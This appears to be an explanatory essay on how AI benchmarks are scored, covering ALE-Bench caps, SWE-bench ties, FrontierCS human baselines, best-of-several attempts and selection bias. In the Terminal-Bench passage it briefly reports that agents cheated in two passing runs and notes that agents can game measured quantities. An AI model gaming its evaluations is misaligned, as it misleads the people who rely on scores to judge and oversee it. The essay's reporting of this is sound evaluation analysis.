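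The linear score ties the top ten models in both groups. It can go above the reference, but a few problems with enormous score ranges account for most of the total. The uncapped log-ratio separates the top ten in the later group but ties them in the earlier group.

A run's percentile score is the share of a fixed pool of runs that it beats. Here the pool consists of the earlier models' runs, and the models fall into two tiers in both groups. However, changing which models are in the pool reverses the order of up to a third of pairs. A run that beats the whole pool also cannot score any higher, which may be why percentiles separate the later models less clearly than the log-ratio does.

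The log-ratio capped at 3 separates the earlier models into two tiers and the later ones into three, and it agrees well with the contest ratings. When Dong and colleagues rank the models separately on two random halves of the problems, the agreement between the halves is slightly higher with the log-ratio (0.83) than with the median-human bar (0.81) or the capped score (0.79).

These results support graded credit above the reference more strongly than they support the logarithm. Six bars per problem produce the same numbers of tiers as the logarithm does and agree with the contest ratings at least as well. The ratings come from placings in contests like these, so they are not an independent measure of skill. Imajuku and colleagues also advise against using them to evaluate AI systems because one exceptional result can raise a rating too much.

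A low bar also mostly affects the top of the ranking. Over all 95 later models, agreement with the contest ratings is 0.91 for the median-human bar and 0.94 for the capped log-ratio, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The pass-or-fail score is therefore nearly as good for choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but it fails for choosing between two of the best.

### Why the proposed cap is at 3

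Dong and colleagues propose averaging the log-ratio over tasks, with each task's score floored at the baseline and capped at 3. The cap limits how much one task can add to the average, but the choice of 3 is a convention and does not follow from the derivation of the logarithm.

Other designers have picked different limits. *GateTruth* (2026), which tests models on chip design, caps scores at 1.5 times the human baseline. Toromanoff and colleagues capped scores at 200% of the human record for Atari games that can go on for ever.

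The exact value of the cap seems to matter little on ALE-Bench, where only 4% of runs reach it. Dong and colleagues varied it from 2 to no cap, and agreement with the contest ratings stayed between 0.90 and 0.94. They write that the tiers did not change either, but in their table the earlier models form two tiers with the cap at 3 and one without it. They take that difference as support for the cap, but the support is weak because the index is almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.70.

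To reach the cap of 3, an agent must improve on the baseline by the cube of the reference's improvement. If an expert made a program 5 times faster, the agent must make it 125 times faster, which is 25 times as fast as the expert's version. An agent may occasionally find an improvement that large. If many agents do so on the same task, the expert's version was probably far from the best people could do, which is why Dong and colleagues treat frequent capping as a sign of a weak reference.

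This sign is less reliable when the expert gained very little. With an expert speedup of 1.2, the lowest that Dong and colleagues accepted on SWE-fficiency, an agent reaches the cap at a speedup of 1.73. That is only 1.44 times as fast as the expert's version, which a good agent could plausibly achieve even if the expert was competent. A designer therefore needs to check the distance between the anchors before blaming the reference.

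### Ties that have nothing to do with a cap

Many benchmarks grade solutions only as pass or fail. On SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix 500 real software problems, and tests determine whether each fix passes. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries all solve the same 285 problems and all fail the same 51, so their ranking depends on the other 164. Among the top thirty, none of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries differed significantly.

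Deleting the problems that every agent solves doesn't help distinguish agents with neighbouring ranks. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 problems that distinguish at least some of the top twenty, the spread of scores in the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 percentage points. Still, no neighbouring pair differed significantly, because a significance test that compares two agents problem by problem already ignores the problems on which they agree. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 problems and a wider range of agents, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

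Errors in the tests also make agents harder to rank. Dong and colleagues re-checked fixes that had passed, using stricter tests, and 17.7% of the median agent's fixes failed. Correcting for this reduced the top tier of the top thirty from 23 agents to five, but still didn't separate any two agents next to each other in the ranking. Better tests, more tasks or more attempts would help here, but allowing scores above the reference wouldn't.

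In the re-run of 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, whose tests measure a quantity, four models each attempted every task three times. Pass-or-fail scoring tied Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their median errors on a task of recovering a machine-learning model ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all 13 tasks, 69% of passing runs beat the benchmark's own solution.

Despite these differences on single tasks, the measured quantities did not rank the models much better overall than pass or fail did. They separated four of the six pairs, and pass or fail separated three. Dong and colleagues could no longer distinguish the additional pair, Opus and Gemini, when they compared only the runs that passed. With three attempts per task, the evidence that graded scores rank these four models better is weak.

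The remedy applies to only a minority of current agent tasks. Dong and colleagues found 18 suitable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified (a test of computer use) and 20 from τ²-bench (a test of conversational agents). Work that a person grades against a list of criteria, such as a business report, also lacks a suitable quantity to measure. Where one exists, agents can try to game it. In two of the passing runs in the Terminal-Bench experiment, the agent had cheated, and both runs stood out in the printed measurements.

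### Other explanations for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues looked for causes of saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer test items tended to be more saturated, though the effect of age was modest: 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. Private test data made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had it.

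Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between "open-ended" and "closed-ended" benchmarks. They call a benchmark open-ended if the model writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a list, so the finding doesn't apply to tasks with no known best answer. Their study didn't compare scoring rules, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the re-scoring results. Consistent with those results, however, they reject the idea that a benchmark is saturated once models reach human level, because models can still differ above that level if the scale records the difference.

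*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) attributes ties between models to a shortage of hard questions. As models solve the easier items, only the hardest ones still separate them, and writing those takes scarce, expensive experts. This explanation is most convincing for tests with right answers, where partial credit can't distinguish two models that answer everything correctly. On ALE-Bench, the problems stayed the same and only the scoring changed, so a lack of harder problems can't explain the ties there.

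Models that tie on accuracy can still differ in other ways. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. The best agents scored between 97% and 100% on its 39 tasks but differed in cost and in consistency between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Dong and colleagues found that the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among four agents in the same tier. Dong and colleagues report cost separately because a score that combined it with quality would mostly rank the agents by price.

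Transcripts of how models reached correct answers can also be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts from tasks that both models had solved, and used the judge's verdicts to predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times lower than a simple baseline's, but that baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that every new model is only as good as the average of the previous half-year's models. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which used an approach to solving problems that did not appear in the earlier transcripts.

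## From task scores to claims about human experts

Mang and colleagues published FrontierCS in December 2025. Human experts averaged 95.41 out of 100 on its 107 contest problems, and the best model at the time, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averaged 29.37. The researchers concluded that leading models "still lag far behind human experts". The scores are for programs, so what they imply about people depends on who wrote the human programs and under what conditions.

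The human average comes from expert-written reference solutions, one for each problem. It doesn't show how a typical expert would do or how much experts differ. Mang and colleagues drew the same conclusion about their 49 research problems, but for those they list averages only for the models, the highest being 29.40.

### Why the human average is below 100

Some human solutions in FrontierCS earn less than full marks, like the best square packing at 95. The reason is easiest to see in a research task on rewriting code for graphics processors, where

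score = 100 × (1 − new runtime / original runtime)

An expert who makes the code 10 times faster gets 90, and one who makes it 20 times faster gets 95. Nobody can get 100, because that would require a runtime of zero. A human average of 95 is therefore not evidence that the experts made mistakes.

### Same models, different problems

By late January 2026, Mang and colleagues had expanded the contest track to 172 problems. The human average was now 86.99 and Gemini 3.0 Pro's was 33.12, so the gap had shrunk from 66 points to 54 in six weeks. Neither the experts nor the model had changed. If the scores on the original 107 problems stayed the same, the averages on the 65 added problems follow by subtraction:

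| | 107 problems, December | 172 problems, January | 65 added problems (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 95.41 | 86.99 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 29.37 | 33.12 | 39 |
| Grok 4 | 13.67 | 24.04 | 41 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 12.65 | 24.83 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 10.87 | 23.10 | 43 |

GPT-5's average more than doubled because the new problems suited it better. Anyone who compared the December figure from the paper with the January figure from the leaderboard would mistake the change in problems for rapid progress.

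### One draft against finished work

The models had to answer in a single reply, within 20 minutes. They could not run their code, see test results or use any tools. The human experts had none of these limits. The Treasure Packing reference improves on a program that had already won a contest, and in the symbolic regression task the human expert used software made for finding formulas. The headline gap is therefore the difference between a model's single untested attempt and a person's finished work.

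A small change in the instructions can change scores a great deal. In the polyomino task, GPT-5 often stored the packing as a list of moves, the format required for the answer, which made it awkward to check for overlaps. About 30% of its attempts were invalid, and the rest scored between 20 and 70. Mang and colleagues then added one sentence telling it to keep the grid in a two-dimensional array and convert it to a list of moves at the end. Invalid attempts fell to about 10%, and nearly 80% of attempts scored between 80 and 85. The hint came from people who knew what was going wrong, so the higher scores partly reflect their knowledge. Still, the first scores clearly underestimated how good a program GPT-5 could write.

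More thinking time did not have the same effect. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 on the contest problems at medium reasoning effort and 12.6 at high effort.

Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's library of ready-to-run evaluations, offers a comparison between single replies and runs in which the model could execute code. The scores here run from 0 to 1, with standard errors after the ± sign:

| | One reply | With tools |
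|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, contest problems | 0.119 ± 0.038 | 0.207 ± 0.056 |
| GPT-5.1, contest problems | 0.076 ± 0.031 | 0.110 ± 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, research problems | 0.172 ± 0.045 | 0.194 ± 0.046 |
| GPT-5.1, research problems | 0.082 ± 0.032 | 0.132 ± 0.043 |

All four scores are higher with tools, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each contest figure covers only 43 of the 172 problems, and the runs with tools used a new random selection for each model, so some of Sonnet's apparent gain may come from easier problems. Even ignoring that, the gain of 0.088 is only about 1.3 times its standard error. A missing software package and failed downloads also affected the runs with tools. The maintainers later fixed these faults but did not repeat the runs.

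The difference is larger between two tests that were supposed to be alike. With a single reply per problem, GPT-5.1 scored 20.64 out of 100 on the January leaderboard but the equivalent of 7.6 in the Inspect Evals run. The choice of 43 problems is unlikely to explain a gap of four standard errors. Part of the gap may come from the model's reasoning effort, which Mang and colleagues set to high in their December tests but the commands published by Inspect Evals don't set.

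### Fifty calls instead of one

Repeated feedback produced a much clearer improvement. *AdaEvolve* (2026) applied evolutionary search to the 172 contest problems, using GPT-5 to rewrite programs. Each search method made 50 calls to the model per problem and saw how its programs scored along the way:

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one call | 20.64 | 0 |
| GEPA | 43.04 | 33.68 |
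| ShinkaEvolve | 47.79 | 46.22 |
| OpenEvolve | 50.75 | 56.37 |
| AdaEvolve | 61.33 | 75.15 |

The single-call score matches GPT-5.1's on the January leaderboard, where GPT-5 has 23.10, so it may be from the wrong model. From either starting score, AdaEvolve closed about three-fifths of the gap to the human average without using a better model. *EvoX* (2026), a related method, reached a mean of 62.6 and a median of 75.5.

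*EvoX* describes a score of 100 as the best known human or optimal solution. The human references average 87, so a mean of 62.6 is closer to the human level than it would be if they averaged 100. However, these searches choose programs by the benchmark's own scores, so part of the gain may come from fitting its particular test cases.

### The best of several attempts

A simpler way to use more computing is to have the model attempt each problem several times and keep the best answer. With five attempts per problem, Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on the original 107 problems rose from 29.37 to 52.06. The average over all five attempts was 29.51, so the whole gain came from keeping the best answer.

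How much a model gains from extra attempts depends on how much its answers vary. Suppose one model scores 30 on every attempt, while another scores 100 on one attempt in five and 0 on the others. The second model averages 20, but its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so its expected best-of-five score is 67. The first model still gets 30. Similarly, on the January leaderboard, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 are almost tied with one attempt, at 33.12 and 32.40, but about nine points apart with five, at 56.09 and 47.19.

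The best of five attempts is a fair measure if the user can tell which attempt is best. A company that needs one dense packing can measure all five and use the best, just as the grader does. Choosing among programs that have to work on unseen inputs is harder. On *OWE-Bench*, where hidden cases decide the score, picking the best of eight attempts after grading raises Claude Fable 5.2's score from 54.6% to 68.3%. According to *OWE-Bench*, agents that choose by their own test results keep about half of this kind of gain, which would put Fable at roughly 61%.

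Comparing the best of five model attempts with a single human solution also favours the model, unless the human solution is the best of several. TasteVal favours the human experts instead, since it compares a model's average run with the best expert's. Anyone claiming that a model has matched "an expert" should therefore report the number of attempts on both sides.

### Contests with a shared clock

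Live contests avoid some of these problems because people and models work on the same task at the same time. Frontier-CS's blog describes one at Calico, a programming contest at the University of California, Berkeley. The organisers included an open-ended problem on which contestants scored only if they beat a frontier AI. More than 2,000 people took part, and only one submission beat the strongest AI agent.

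This result is compatible with the large human lead on the benchmark because the people are different. FrontierCS drew its contest problems from experts at the level of finalists in the world championship for university programming teams, while a campus contest attracts entrants of all levels. The 2,000 contestants who didn't beat the agent also include those who never attempted the problem. The result also covers only one problem, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would compare over a hundred.

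AI agents have competed against stronger human fields in the AtCoder contests, the source of ALE-Bench's problems. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked alone for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists. It led for part of the contest before a veteran competitor overtook it near the end. OpenAI sponsored the event and did not reveal which model it had entered.

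In another AtCoder contest, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI finished ahead of all 804 human participants. It cost about $1,300 to run. The agent wrote and analysed many programs in parallel, so it did more work than any single contestant could in the same time. This difference matters for a claim that the model is more skilled than the people it beat, though it hardly matters to someone who just wants the best program by the deadline. The result of a single contest also depends a lot on luck.

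### Tasks that models have to fail

A benchmark's low scores can also come from how its designers chose the tasks. Before FrontierCS admits a contest problem, a reviewer checks that the human reference is significantly stronger than the best model's solution. This check excluded problems on which a model had already matched the expert, so it guaranteed that human experts would lead in December 2025, though not by how much.

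OWE-Bench also lowers scores by rejecting tasks on which a leading agent gets two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, and the effect can be large. Suppose an agent's scores on the candidate tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, for an average of 50. If the designers drop every task on which it scores 67 or more, its average falls to about 33, although the agent is as capable as before. Only 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed OWE-Bench's automated checks made the final set, but other reviews removed tasks too, so difficulty accounts for only part of that reduction. *OWE-Bench* describes low scores as "partly a consequence of benchmark construction".

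Choosing tasks that are hard for models makes sense because a task that every leading agent nearly completes can't show much improvement. But the scores then no longer describe ordinary work. Models that score 30 on these tasks may do far better on the problems that engineers or programmers meet in a normal week.

Chance can also affect the selection. OWE-Bench selects tasks using three attempts, so an easier task may stay in the benchmark because an agent happened to do badly on all three. The same agent would probably score a little higher on that task if tested again.

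Later models' scores on the same tasks remain informative because nobody chose the tasks with those models in mind. An increase from 30 to 60 on a fixed set is real progress on that set. But it doesn't show that models have closed half the distance to human experts in general, because the starting score was artificially low.

### What an average can hide

Even with fair conditions and a representative set of tasks, one number for the whole benchmark can mislead. On the FrontierCS contest problems, a model has a mean score of 20.64 out of 100 but a median of 0, so at least half of the problems earn nothing and the rest average at least 41. The model often fails completely and sometimes does fairly well, but a reader who saw only the mean could think it was consistently weak.

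A few tasks can also determine most of the total. When Dong and colleagues scored ALE-Bench linearly, with no cap, the top 5% of tasks (two of the 40 contests) contributed 79% of the total. They would have contributed 5% with equal shares, and they contributed 11% on the log-ratio scale. A statement that a model is several times better than the median contestant could therefore depend mostly on two problems.

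SWE-fficiency has the opposite difficulty, because its official score uses a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores. Suppose two agents speed up four programs, and each score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's:

| | Scores on four tasks | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Agent B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

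Agent A matches the expert on three of four tasks but ranks below an agent that matches the expert on none. If Agent A's score on the fourth task were 0.01, its harmonic mean would drop to 0.04.

If each of the expert's four programs takes 10 seconds, running them all takes 40 seconds. Agent A's versions take 130 seconds in total and Agent B's take 80, so their harmonic means, 40/130 = 0.31 and 40/80 = 0.5, are ratios of total running time. The harmonic mean is the right average for someone who has to run every program once, but not for estimating how often an agent matches an expert, which Agent A does 75% of the time.

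### Models against published code

The most recent results use a different kind of human reference. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 48 tasks across 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. All but one come from code that researchers released with a paper. They delete the part that implements the paper's main contribution and ask an agent to write a replacement, using the deleted code as the reference.

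The conditions are much closer to real research than in the original benchmark. An agent has five hours in the repository and can run its code. It can also submit versions to learn how they score on a development set. At the end it chooses one version, and a separate judge tests it on workloads that include cases the agent has never seen. A run passes only if this version meets the threshold on every metric and every workload.

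Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). Each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed. With one run per task, the 58% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

On this scale, human experts would score far below 95. One task is to speed up video generation, and passing requires a runtime at most 0.96 times that of the researchers' own program. That program would fail, because its ratio to itself is 1. The pass rate is therefore the share of tasks on which an agent beat a particular published program, and 100% is not the human level.

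"Beat" also has a technical meaning here. On the video task, a solution can beat the reference with slightly lower picture quality, by up to 0.25 decibels on one measure. The rule can also be strict. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and, on average, closer to the output of the full, slow method, but it failed because two clips missed the limits on image quality. Most runs that scored higher than the reference overall failed on at least one metric or workload.

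A pass also doesn't show how good the replacement is. In a task on private database lookups, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, an idea used in disk arrays to recover lost data. No other passing run reduced the size of a lookup by nearly as much, but GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher score with a far smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues found the checksum idea only by reading the submitted code. In another task, on circuits that schedule network traffic, the fastest design by Opus 5.5 got the highest score even though it was the largest passing circuit, because size didn't affect the score.

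Mang and colleagues recommend a statistical model in place of a simple average. It gives each agent a strength and each metric, or group of metrics, a difficulty, and estimates both from all the runs together. Leaving aside the random variation between runs, the chance of beating a metric is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − strength))

A task's difficulty is the strength at which an agent would pass half the time, and each extra unit of strength multiplies an agent's odds of passing by about 2.7. The median task's difficulty is about the strength of Opus 5.5. The method makes better use of near misses than a pass rate does, but it doesn't put people on the scale, because the human reference result can't beat itself and so has no strength.

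The ranking also depends on the budget per run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at the smallest budgets, though its costs are uncertain, and Opus 5.5 leads at the largest.

These results support the fairly strong claim that in five hours an agent can often write code that outperforms what specialists published. They support a weaker claim about research ability, because the specialists had to find the problem and invent an approach, whereas the agent received a working repository with the missing functions still named and called. The agent could also check its progress against a score, up to 100 times on many tasks. The sandbox prevented agents from downloading the original code, but models may have seen some of the papers in training. Researchers who want to demonstrate an idea may also stop tuning their code once it works well enough to publish, so writing a faster version doesn't necessarily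 mean that the agent could have had the idea.
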